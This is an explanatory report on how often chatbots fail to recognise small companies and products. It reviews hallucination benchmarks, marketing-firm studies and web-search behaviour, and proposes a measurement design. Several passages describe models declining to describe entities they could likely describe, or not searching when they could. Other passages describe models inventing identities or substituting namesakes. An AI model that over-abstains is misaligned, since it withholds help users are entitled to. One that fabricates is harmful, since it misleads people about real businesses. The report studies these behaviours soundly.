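The researchers removed questions whose source websites tell AI developers not to use their pages for training. This cut the set by 30%, from 2,664 questions to 1,855. They note that the information needed for niche questions may exist on very few websites. The filter makes sense for a test of recall, since a model can't be expected to recall pages that weren't in its training data, but it also removes some of the entities that a model is least likely to know. If Brennock Dosing's website blocked AI training crawlers, for example, the filter would have removed a question based on it.

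SimpleQA Verified sorts replies into right, wrong and not attempted, and combines them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × R × A ÷ (R + A)

R is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly, and A is the percentage of attempted questions that it answered correctly. The table covers six of the 13 models tested in 2025.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
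| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8 | 69.1 | 3.1 | 28.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 |

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same F1 score, but Gemini gave more than four times as many wrong answers. If a user asked about an obscure name, Claude would usually decline to answer, while Gemini would usually make something up. That difference matters most to the user, but F1 alone doesn't show it.

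Accuracy has since improved. Kalai and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the original SimpleQA questions correctly. The two sets are roughly comparable, since Haas and colleagues found that average scores on them were almost identical.

Haas and colleagues also found that non-recognition replies are hard to grade. They had a model grade each reply ten times, then read the replies whose grades varied most. In one, a model could not find a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, born in 1988, and suggested that he might have played at a lower level. In another, a model discussed a character in the television series *Severance* but declined to say how many years he had worked in his department. The researchers rewrote the grading instructions so that replies like these would consistently count as not attempted. This makes the scores more reliable, but it groups non-recognition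 replies with attribute abstentions.

### Random entities from Wikidata

KGHaluBench, the test of 25 models on random Wikidata entities, comes closer to measuring recognition because models must describe what an entity is. Robertson and colleagues gave each model ten rounds of 150 questions, each requesting an overview of about 200 words that covered three specific facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. They told the models to reply in detail if they recognised the entity, and to say they could not answer if they didn't know it well enough.

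The table shows selected models' results as percentages. Robertson and colleagues published the abstention rates, and the other columns follow from those and their hallucination rates.

| Model | Right entity | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22.2 | 21.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.1 | 21.5 | 0.4 |
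| GPT-5 Mini | 46.5 | 3.9 | 49.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 10.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 82.6 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0 | 6.6 | 49.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 56.6 | 6.5 | 36.9 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the pair compared earlier, differ only in how often they abstain instead of hallucinating. GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini are a similar pair of newer models, both with training data up to June 2024. GPT-5 Mini hallucinated 18 percentage points less often, but it also described the right entity 32 points less often. If the two had learned about the same amount, GPT-5 Mini missed nearly two correct descriptions for each hallucination it avoided. They may not have, so this is only suggestive. Still, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 are unlikely to have had no usable information about half of the entities when other models from the same year could describe more than three-quarters of them.

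Larger models improved more at identifying the entity than at getting the details right. Excluding abstentions, the share of replies about the wrong entity fell from 55% in models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to 12% in the large proprietary ones, a drop of 43 points. The share of wrong or missing details fell by only about 25 points, and roughly 40% of the large models' replies still contained exactly one such error. A model can therefore describe an obscure company correctly but get its founding year wrong.

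The figures for "right entity" are probably too high. An automatic filter accepted a reply if it was similar enough to the entity's Wikipedia description. Nine people checked a sample and found that, at the researchers' preferred setting, about a third of the accepted replies described something else. A vague reply can pass such a filter. For example, a model could produce a plausible overview of a painting called *Portrait of a Merchant* from the title alone.

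On the benchmark's main score, a model can earn up to three points per question, one for each fact, or one point for abstaining. A model that declined every question would therefore score about 33%, higher than six of the 25 models did.

KGHaluBench includes businesses, but Robertson and colleagues do not report separate results for them. The overall abstention rates can't be used instead, because the researchers deliberately favoured less common entity types, such as paintings, when sampling.

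### AA-Omniscience

The most recent results come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the researchers tested them on models from many laboratories.

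One question is about the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The expected answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly right, "28.0" counts as wrong, and a reply that the model can't be certain without checking a source counts as not attempting the question.

The prompt tells models that admitting they don't know, or need more context or tools, is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model sorts the replies, and the researchers compute three figures:

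accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The net score works like the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate but also gave more wrong answers. Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

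Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* listed hallucination rates for 26 models, ranging from 22% (a version of Grok 4.20) to 94%. GPT-5.4 was at 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 61%, so some of the most capable models of the time often answered instead of declining when they didn't know.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis updated its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark by removing questions that had become too easy. On 1 November, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

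Gemini 4 Carbon's two scores are enough to work out roughly how it replied. Let c be the share of questions it got right and i the share it got wrong. The net score gives the first equation below, and the hallucination rate gives the second:

c − i = 0.54

i = 0.11 × (1 − c)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 1.11c = 0.65, so c is about 0.59 and i about 0.05. The model declined or was partly right on the remaining 37%. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong and declined or been partly right on the other 10%. The table applies the same arithmetic to three models from the launch.

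| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (November 2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 (November 2025) | 39% | 39% | 22% | about 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |

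The improvement within a year is large, and the figures understate it because the newer questions are harder on average. It has two separate parts, recalling more facts and declining to answer when recall fails. Claude Fable 5.1 recalls far more than the leaders of 2025, but it still usually answers when it lacks the fact. Gemini 4 Carbon gives fewer right answers but declines far more readily. Excluding partly right answers, about 93% of its answers were right, compared with 76% for Claude Fable 5.1.

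One model has a hallucination rate of 69% but answers more than two-thirds of all questions correctly. The rate covers only the questions the model didn't get right, so extra knowledge need not lower it. A model can also lower its rate just by declining to answer more often. Contrary to Stanford HAI's interpretation, a lower rate therefore doesn't imply that a model is more knowledgeable or better at knowing when it is unsure.

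Gemini 4 Argon may be an example. It was not among the top three, so its net score was at most 46. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, it was right on at most about 48% of questions, and it declined or was only partly right on about half. A model this cautious would probably often say it didn't recognise small companies, including some it could have described.

### How far into the long tail these tests reach

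A question can be hard even when it is about a well-known entity. SimpleQA Verified includes a question about the longitude of Lilongwe in decimal degrees. Few people could answer it, but any current model will recognise Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The published examples from AA-Omniscience cover subjects such as JavaScript errors and a well-documented line of court cases. A model that declines to answer them is showing attribute abstention. At launch, GPT-5.1 had the best net score in business, but the business questions test expert knowledge, not whether a model has heard of a particular twelve-person firm.

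The tests that do select rare entities mostly take them from Wikipedia or from databases linked to it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, includes a recall test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, so that the model has probably seen the information in training. Such rules are reasonable, but they exclude entities below a certain level of fame, as the table shows.

| Test | What an entity or fact needs to be included |
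|---|---|
| PopQA | Recorded Wikipedia page views, which may be fewer than 100 a week |
| *Head-to-Tail* (Sun and colleagues) | An entry in DBpedia, IMDb, Goodreads or a database of academic work |
| KGHaluBench (Robertson and colleagues) | A Wikipedia page and at least three usable facts in Wikidata |
| *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski) | A Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten statements in Wikidata |
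| Recall test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* | An answer that Wikipedia supports |
| SimpleQA Verified (Haas and colleagues) | Web sources that do not block AI developers |

Brennock Dosing has no Wikipedia article and would fail nearly all of these requirements. Even an entity at the bottom of PopQA's scale, with 50 page views a week, is much better documented than a typical small manufacturer. The accuracy and abstention rates for "tail" entities are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how well models know such firms.

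Li's questions about computer scientists cover more obscure people because they come from publication databases, which can include researchers who have no Wikipedia article. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 59% for researchers with at least 10,000 citations, 16% for those with 100 to 499, and 7% for those with fewer than 100. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a rate above 15%.

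A well-known piece of work could outweigh a low citation count. Models recognised researchers at least 86% of the time if the researchers had a Wikipedia page or were associated with a software tool that more than 10,000 users had starred on the code-sharing site GitHub. Li suggests that tutorials and blog posts about such tools carry the researcher's name. Similarly, a model might recognise a small firm with one widely reviewed product more easily than a much larger firm that supplies parts to other manufacturers, but this is speculative until someone tests it on firms.

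Shared names distort many of the results for rare entities. *LongTailQA* (Xion, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) found that 8 to 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA and two similar sets referred to entities whose names were not unique. Suppose one question was "In which town is Brennock based?" and the expected answer was the pump maker's town. A model that named the distillery's town would be marked wrong, although its answer was true of the better-known Brennock. When Xion and colleagues rewrote the questions to specify the entity, accuracy improved by up to 24.7%.

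The right answer is also harder to establish for rare entities. Li audited the three hardest tiers and found that about 12% of the questions drawn from Wikidata used an ambiguous name. When Li tried to add a wider range of facts about obscure entities, 33% to 46% of the candidates failed a check against other web pages. A benchmark that skips such checks will mark some correct answers as wrong, most often for the entities that models know least about.

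These errors exaggerate the gap between rare and common entities, but they probably don't explain most of it. When Li removed 89 questions with ambiguous names or other faults from the final set of 1,400, the estimates of how much leading models know changed by less than 5%.

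## How often models fail to recognise real companies and products

The share of real companies that a model fails to recognise depends on the sample of companies, the model, the wording of the question and whether the model can search the web. Published figures for similar failures range from under 1% to 59%, but most of them do not measure this share directly.

The measured failure rate depends heavily on which companies are in the sample. Suppose a model fails to recognise 2% of household names, 30% of regional firms and 80% of tiny firms like Brennock Dosing. On a list with 80% household names, 15% regional firms and 5% tiny firms, the model fails 10% of the time. On a list with 5% household names, 15% regional firms and 80% tiny firms, it fails 69% of the time. Most businesses are tiny, but the lists that researchers can easily get, such as stock-market indices and the clients of marketing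 companies, contain few of them.

Much of the data comes from companies in generative engine optimisation, the business of getting brands into chatbots' answers. These companies have records that academics lack, but they also profit when businesses worry about what chatbots tell customers.

### The claim of 99.4% recognition

The most quoted figure comes from *The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2025), which tested 112 products picked at random from the top 500 on the 2025 leaderboard of Product Hunt, a website where users vote on products launched by start-ups. Each product had at least 200 votes and a working website. In December 2025, Sharma gave ChatGPT and Perplexity three prompts about each product. The first asked what it is, the second asked the model to "tell me about" it, and the third asked whether the model had heard of it and what it does. ChatGPT, without web search, succeeded in 334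 of 336 replies (99.4%). Perplexity, which searches the web, succeeded in 317 (94.3%).

Sharma counted a reply as recognition if the product's name appeared anywhere in it, so even "I'm not familiar with" followed by the name would pass. Of the six example replies about Brennock Dosing at the start of this report, five contain the firm's full name and would pass, including the one denying that the firm exists and the one describing invented hospital software. Only the reply about the whisky distillery would fail, because it shortens the name to "Brennock". An invented firm would pass about as often as a real one, but Sharma did not test any invented names.

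Many of the product names are also ordinary words. When Sharma counted mentions on the forum Reddit, posts about mouse cursors and solar panels inflated the totals for products called Cursor and Solar, so Sharma set aside 52 of the 112 products with such names. The same 52 products account for 156 of the 336 replies in the recognition test, where an explanation of solar power passes as an answer to "What is Solar?"

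The model's age is another reason for doubt. Sharma used GPT-4o mini. *Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same model, gives its full version name, ending in the date 18 July 2024. Its training text must stop before then, at least five months before the first launch of 2025. Sharma also writes that products launched in January 2025 can't be in ChatGPT's training data. A few products may be older than their place on the leaderboard suggests. Cursor, for instance, is probably the code editor, which dates from 2023. But if most of the 112 were new, the model can't have learned about nearly all of them in training, and it is much more likely to have just repeated their names.

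Perplexity's score fits this explanation. Perplexity scored five points lower than a model that can't look up new products, even though looking them up should help it recognise more of them. Perhaps its replies more often spelled product names differently or left them out.

The 99.4% figure is therefore compatible with almost any true recognition rate. Someone would have to read and sort the 336 replies to find the true rate.

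### Recognising a product and recommending it

Sharma's second figure, 3.32%, is the share of ChatGPT's replies that mentioned a product when the question didn't name it. Each product had seven of these questions, such as "What are the best [Category] tools launched in 2025?" Sharma calls the difference between the two figures a 30-to-1 visibility gap.

A model can score low here even on products it recognises. If 100 tools compete in a category and each reply lists five, the average tool will appear in 5% of replies even if the model knows all 100. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the mentions were spread. All 26 of ChatGPT's mentions went to six products, which came up in more than four of their seven questions on average, and the other 106 products never came up.

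*Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey published in September, raises two objections to the comparison. First, an answer counts as a success merely if it contains the exact name. Second, the two sets of questions are different tasks, since one supplies the name and the other asks for something new, so wording alone can't explain the gap. Martinez accepts the study as an illustration of those two tasks but not as an estimate for any market.

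Martinez also uses an invented example to show why the two tasks should not be merged into one score, since the mix of questions can change which system ranks higher. One system succeeds on 30% of open questions and 90% of questions that name the brand, while the other succeeds on 50% and 60%, respectively. If a fifth of the questions are open, the first system scores 78% overall and the second 58%. If four-fifths are open, the first scores 42% and the second 52%.

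A larger dataset has the same problem. Kumar (2026), of Ranqo, which sells brand tracking, analysed about 102,000 replies from five chatbots about 102 brands between March and May 2026 in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*. When the question named the brand, the first round of replies mentioned it 94% to 100% of the time. Kumar calls this result "largely trivial", because an answer to "what does Razorpay do" will nearly always contain the word Razorpay. For the same reason, such mentions don't confirm that a brand exists in the chatbot's index, although Kumar writes that they do.

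Household names appeared in 73% of replies to unbranded questions, established mid-market brands in 44% and small brands in 11%. The decline resembles the fall in recall as entities get rarer, but a model may recognise a small brand and still recommend its rivals. Kumar also assigned brands to the three groups partly by whether they had a Wikipedia article, and even the small brands have an established presence on the web.

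For *87% Of UK Businesses Are Invisible In AI Search, New Study Finds*, LLM Listed, an agency that sells AI visibility, checked whether 500 businesses appeared in chatbots' answers to commercial questions. The 87% figure doesn't measure whether the chatbots could describe those businesses when asked about them by name.

### Counts of "I don't know"

Two other marketing companies did count the replies in which a chatbot declined to answer. XFunnel's *Which AI engine actually knows your product features?* uses data up to August 2025, covering 270,907 questions about 437 client companies. Each question was about something the company was known to offer, such as delivery to the United Arab Emirates, so the right answer was always yes. The table gives percentages, and its last column is calculated from the others.

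| Chatbot | Yes (right) | "I don't know" | No (wrong) | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 84 | 10 | 6 | 93 |
| Perplexity | 78 | 10 | 12 | 87 |
| Claude | 38 | 59 | 3 | 93 |

Claude and Copilot were equally accurate when they answered, but Claude answered less often, which XFunnel attributes to its caution. Access to search may also have contributed, since ChatGPT confirmed 76% of the features with browsing and 67% without it.

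The 59% figure does not measure how often chatbots fail to recognise companies. A chatbot can have detailed information about a company but none on whether it delivers to the Emirates, and declining to answer would then be attribute abstention. The test also rewards agreement, because a program that answered yes to every question would score 100%. To correct this, XFunnel would need to add questions about features that the companies lack.

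ChatGPT without browsing fell from 83% in April to 67% in August. A new version of the model or a change in the client list seems a more likely cause than outdated information, which is XFunnel's explanation. A model's weights don't lose facts over time, and few companies change that many of their features in four months.

In *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive studied 28,123 replies about itself from six AI products in May and June 2026. On average, 31.2% of replies gave no answer and 2.8% were wrong. Claude had the highest share of replies with no answer, at 46.3%.

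Most of these non-answers had little to do with recognition. Non-answers made up 80.3% of replies to questions that asked for a comparison with other agencies, but at most 9.6% of replies to direct questions, such as where Seer has its headquarters, because 90.4% of those replies were accurate. For the overall rate to be 31%, about a third of all replies must have been to comparison questions, which would account for roughly 27 of the 31 percentage points. The non-answers also seem to include replies that listed agencies in Philadelphia and left Seer out, which is a failure to recommend it.

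In its typical non-answer, Claude treated the agency as known, giving its own training cutoff date and suggesting Seer's website for current details of the team. Seer is also well documented, and chatbots cited 9,240 different websites in their replies about it. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how models respond to questions about a firm with only three or four web pages about it.

### Confusion with another business

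The best-known figure for how often models mistake a company for a namesake is one company in 20. It comes from LLM Listed's press release *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (13 August 2026), which also announced a new paid service for correcting such errors. LLM Listed checked what ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity wrote about 250 companies in 20 industries.

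One in 20 would be 12 or 13 companies, so the sampling margin is nearly three percentage points either way. LLM Listed reports some results as shares of companies and others as shares of replies, and what the 5% means depends on whether a single confused reply was enough to include a company in it.

The chatbots identified a company's core purpose correctly in 92% of replies. The other 8% could be any mix of replies that didn't recognise the company, invented an identity for it or confused it with a namesake. The chatbots gave the correct headquarters 85% of the time and the correct founders 70%. Local businesses were four times as likely as national brands to be "materially misunderstood", a category LLM Listed created. The direction of this difference fits the research on rare entities, but its size depends on how LLM Listed applied the label.

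The share of companies that chatbots get wrong at least once can be much higher than the share of replies that contain an error. Lagonsin (2026), in *London SMEs suffer AI misinformation in search tests*, reports that the vendor Searchable compared chatbots' answers about 165 London businesses with official company records and LinkedIn profiles. Half of the small and medium-sized businesses received at least one false fact, against 32% of the large ones. But Searchable ran more than 13,000 tests, or about 79 for each business. If errors occurred independently, a false fact in 0.9% of tests would affect half the businesses, and 0.5% would affect 32%.

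Sostav.ru's *В рекомендациях OpenAI нашли недостоверную информацию о каждой девятой компании* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes a study by Empirank of 182 companies that an OpenAI product had recommended. Empirank found at least one false statement about 20 of the companies (11%). Only 24 of the 1,257 individual statements (1.9%) were false, though Empirank could neither confirm nor refute another 38%.

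Of 182 statements about a company's identity, 181 (99.5%) were correct. The model chose these companies itself, so the sample was unlikely to include a firm it had never encountered, and the figure therefore doesn't measure how often the model recognises companies.

A model can also replace one company's name with another before anyone asks about the company. For *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used a language model to tidy a list of organisations, for example by shortening "Amazon Services Inc." to "Amazon". It changed Glofox to Globax, Southern Hills Eye Care to Southern Hills Health, and Utah Pathology to Utah Neurological. The model didn't need to know anything about these organisations, because it only had to copy part of each name. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate errors, so they don't show how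 common such errors are. Still, a buyer who cleans a supplier list this way could lose Brennock Dosing from it without noticing.

Some models request clarification about which entity the user means. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people chatbots mention in several European markets, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 66 of 105 replies about Ireland, 43 of 150 about Poland, 31 of 150 about the Netherlands and none of 195 about the Baltic countries. The other three models answered without requesting clarification, in some cases about Ohio, presumably because Ohio also has a Dublin. The study also shows that automatic name-matching works poorly for small firms. Of 444 apparent personal names in the Irish replies, 212 had the form of a firm's name, and when a firm has the same name as its owner, it is impossible to tell from the text alone which one the model was referring to.

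*When AI Has Nothing On Your Company, It Describes Someone Else* (Forrester, 2026) warns marketers that chatbots describe the wrong company with full confidence. The title overgeneralises, because models with no information about a company also often decline to answer or describe a business that doesn't exist. How often each of the three outcomes occurs for small firms is still an open question, and the 5% figure in a press release is weak evidence on it.

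### Companies on the stock market

Academic researchers have used sounder methods, but on much larger companies. Shah and colleagues asked models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They sorted the replies by whether they gave a figure within 10% of the truth, a figure further off, or no figure.

Models were right more often about bigger companies. Each tenfold increase in a company's market value multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5 for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4o mini. If GPT-4o gave the right revenue for half of the companies worth $10 billion, it would do so for about 28% of those worth $1 billion and 14% of those worth $100 million.

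Wrong figures also became more common as companies got bigger. A tenfold increase in value multiplied the odds of a wrong figure by about 1.1 for GPT-4o and 1.7 for GPT-4o mini. Since right and wrong figures both become more common with size, replies with no figure must become rarer. This is good evidence that models decline more often as real companies get smaller. But it covers only one hard fact, and a model that can't give a company's revenue for 1995 may still know what the company makes. When Shah and colleagues read 100 GPT replies about the year 2010, 15 contained no figure.

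In a smaller experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o recall and forecast the revenue of 2,751 companies, then choose between "buy", "sell" and "DNK" ("do not have enough knowledge of the company"). It chose DNK more often for smaller companies, and these answers seem to be a direct measure of non-recognition.

The published coefficients suggest otherwise. Across the three choices, the constants add up to almost exactly one and the effects of company size to almost exactly zero, as they would if the coefficients were probabilities. If they are probabilities, GPT-4o chose DNK for about 96% of companies worth $100 million and 76% of those worth $100 billion. GPT-4o certainly recognises most companies worth $100 billion, so its "not enough knowledge" answers must mostly reflect reluctance to give stock tips.

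Shah and colleagues found the same effect of prominence in Spanish football. When they asked Llama 3 70B how many points each club had earned in a season, the odds of a correct answer were about 23 times higher for first-division clubs than for second-division clubs.

Factors other than size also matter. In *When RAG Fails to Equalize*, Havaldar and Santus (2026), who work for the financial data company Bloomberg, tested six models on 2,135 companies from 15 stock-market indices, from the S&P 500 to Ghana's. They used Wikipedia to write multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about the companies' headquarters, founding years, industries and key people.

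Accuracy was higher in large, English-speaking markets. On questions about headquarters, Llama 3.1 8B scored about 28% in its weakest markets and 76% in its strongest, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 52% and 98%. Differences between markets remained after Havaldar and Santus accounted for each company's revenue relative to others in its index. A model may therefore be less accurate about a mid-sized manufacturer in Chile than about an equally large one in Ohio.

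These scores include lucky guesses, because the models had to choose one of the four answers. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random, then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to recalling 68% of the answers, and 28% to recalling only 4%. Llama 3.1 8B could therefore recall the headquarters of hardly any of these listed companies in its weakest markets. Its scores on industry were higher, from 65% to 89%, perhaps because a company's name often indicates its business, as "Dosing" does.

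The test doesn't let models reply "I don't know", so it can't show whether they would have admitted their ignorance. It measures only what they can say. Even the smallest company in the test has an entry in a national index, so it doesn't cover subjects as obscure as a twelve-person firm. The closest evidence for those is still Li's test of computer scientists, in which models recognised 7% of those with fewer than 100 citations.

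### How to measure the rate

A sound estimate is well within reach of a small research team. It would need the following steps:

1. Draw 400 firms at random from an official business register. Registers include dormant companies and shells, so the researchers should keep only firms that trade and have staff.
2. Invent 400 control names on the same patterns as the real ones, and check that neither the register nor a web search contains them.
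3. Put the same neutral question to the model about every name, such as "What do you know about the company Brennock Dosing?"
4. Ask with web search off, then again with it on.
5. Repeat each question in a fresh chat.
6. Have two people sort the replies into the six kinds, checking each description against the register and the firm's own website.

A random draw from a register gives every firm equal weight, so the result is the share of firms that a model fails to recognise. The failure rate per question asked would be lower, because people ask about well-known firms far more often. Both rates are legitimate, but researchers have to state which one they are estimating.

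The fourth step also needs care. In an earlier survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Martinez (2026) points out that a model reached through a developer's interface, the same model with a search tool, and the consumer app are three different systems. A result for one may not hold for the others.

Martinez cites a proposal of seven or eight repeats per question as a starting point. The proposal comes from a study of which sources chatbots cite for a small set of Swiss queries, so Martinez recommends repeating each question until the estimate is precise enough.

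The table shows what the results might look like with search off. The figures are invented.

| Reply | 400 real firms | 400 invented firms |
|---|---|---|
| Correct identification | 15% | – |
| Non-recognition reply | 30% | 42% |
| Denial of existence | 2% | 3% |
| Attribute abstention | 10% | 9% |
| Fabricated identity | 35% | 38% |
| Namesake substitution | 8% | 8% |

This model correctly identifies 15% of the real firms and responds that it doesn't recognise 30%. Reporting only the second figure could suggest that it recognises the other 70%. Attribute abstention is nearly as common for invented firms as for real ones, so a reply that treats a firm as known is not evidence here that the model recognises it. Sharma's scoring rule could give this model 92% on both lists, since only the namesake replies are likely to leave out the full name.

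The margin of error for a percentage from a random sample is approximately:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With a rate p of 30% and n = 400 firms, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 4.5 percentage points either way. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 25.5% to 34.5%. About 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range containing the true rate. For a subgroup of 100 firms, such as those with fewer than ten employees, the margin doubles to 9 points. Halving the 4.5-point margin would take 1,600 firms.

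Asking about each of 400 firms eight times produces 3,200 replies, but they are not independent observations. In Kumar's data on unprompted mentions, 77.5% of the combinations of brand, question and chatbot gave the same result in every run. If recognition is as stable, the repeats will mainly show which minority of firms get varying replies, and the margin of error will still depend on the number of firms.

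There is no general register of products, but medicines regulators and software package indexes publish lists that could serve the same purpose. Researchers could then compare how often models recognise a medicine or package with a direct measure of its use, such as prescriptions or downloads. Most small manufacturers have no such measure for their products.

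## What changes when the model can search the web

Web search lets a chatbot describe a firm that its weights hold no information about. If a user asks what Brennock Dosing makes, the chatbot can read the answer on the firm's website. This takes four steps, and a failure at any of them can lead the chatbot to say it doesn't recognise the firm or to describe it wrongly.

| Step | How it can end in "I have no information" | How it can end in a wrong description |
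|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide whether to search | The chatbot doesn't search, and declines | It doesn't search, and describes a namesake or makes something up |
| 2. Write the query | A misspelt name finds nothing | A query shortened to "Brennock" finds only the whisky distillery |
| 3. Match the results to the entity | It takes the firm's own page for some other firm's and ignores it | It takes the distillery's page for the firm's |
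| 4. Answer | The pages give a slogan and a phone number but not the product | It fills the gap with a guess |

With search off, "I have no information" means that the model produced nothing about the firm from its weights. After a search, it means that the chatbot found no page that it accepted as being about the firm. That is usually better evidence that the firm doesn't exist. Suppose again that 90% of the names on a supplier list are real. If searches find nothing for 10% of the real names and 95% of the invented ones, a "not found" reply lowers the chance that a supplier exists from 90% to 49%. In the earlier example without search, "not familiar" lowered it only to 88%. (These rates are hypothetical.)

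The reply means this only if the chatbot searched. A chatbot with a search tool may give the same reply without using it. Links to web pages suggest that it searched, but a page doesn't prove that a firm is real, since even the invented paperweight maker in Makosiewicz's experiment had a website.

### Whether the model searches at all

Before searching, the model has to recognise that it doesn't know the answer, and it may fail to do so if a name wrongly seems familiar. Claude 3.5 Haiku attributed a paper to Andrej Karpathy that he didn't write, apparently because it recognised his name. It is plausible that familiarity also discourages searching, but that is a separate question. If it does, a model that has learned about Brennock whisky may answer a question about the pump maker of the same name from its weights, without searching.

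In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how commercial models make this decision. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, and 200 about widely known facts. Every question had a "not enough information" option. The table gives percentages for the three products whose searches they could detect with some confidence.

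| Product | Searched: known facts | Searched: news, with a time cue | Searched: news, no time cue | Right on news, search off | Right on news, search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 98 | 82 | 37 | 83 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 99 | 77 | 24 | 83 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 34 | 2 | 39 | 42 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast hardly ever searched needlessly, and they failed to search on only 8 to 10% of the news questions. But they searched less when a question contained no cue such as "recent" or "2025". A question like "What does Brennock Dosing make?" has no such cue, so the lower search rates are more relevant to it.

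Mistral Small was right in 38 of the 39 cases in which it searched. On the other 152 news questions, it chose "not enough information" 90 times without using the tool that would probably have supplied the answer. Its instructions said to search only for current information or for "obscure facts you do not know". Grok had the same instruction and searched far more. (GPT-5 mini never received it, because of an error in the test program.)

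Declining to answer and deciding to search are therefore separate behaviours. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds a similar gap within models, whose internal activity can indicate that they need a tool even when they don't call it. The paper reports that this gap can account for more errors than failing to register the need. If a chatbot with search says it doesn't recognise something, the user should try asking it to search.

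Questions about news are a poor substitute for questions about obscure names, however, because a model can learn to search for recent events without being able to tell which companies it has information about. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses invented entities for its hardest knowledge questions, so the answers can't be in the model's weights. These are closer to the case of Brennock Dosing, but they don't cover names that seem familiar to a model for some reason other than knowledge of the company, product or person.

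In the most relevant experiment, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, had seven models describe 500 real entities that people had mentioned in conversations with ChatGPT. Each model did this without search, with compulsory search, and with the choice of whether to search. Another model scored how factual the descriptions were. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of the models. For each entity, the "best choice" column uses the higher-scoring of the descriptions written without search and with compulsory search.

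| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Best choice | Share searched, own choice | Share searched, best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85 | 86 | 85 | 94 | 32% | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61 | 76 | 72 | 81 | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 81 | 80 | 88 | 56% | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 70 | 83 | 70 | 88 | 0% | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58 | 70 | 70 | 83 | 100% | 57% |

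Mistral never searched, although searching would have improved its description of about half the entities. Llama searched every time, and at least 43% of its searches were unnecessary. GPT-OSS-120B did not search for at least 31% of the entities for which a search would have helped.

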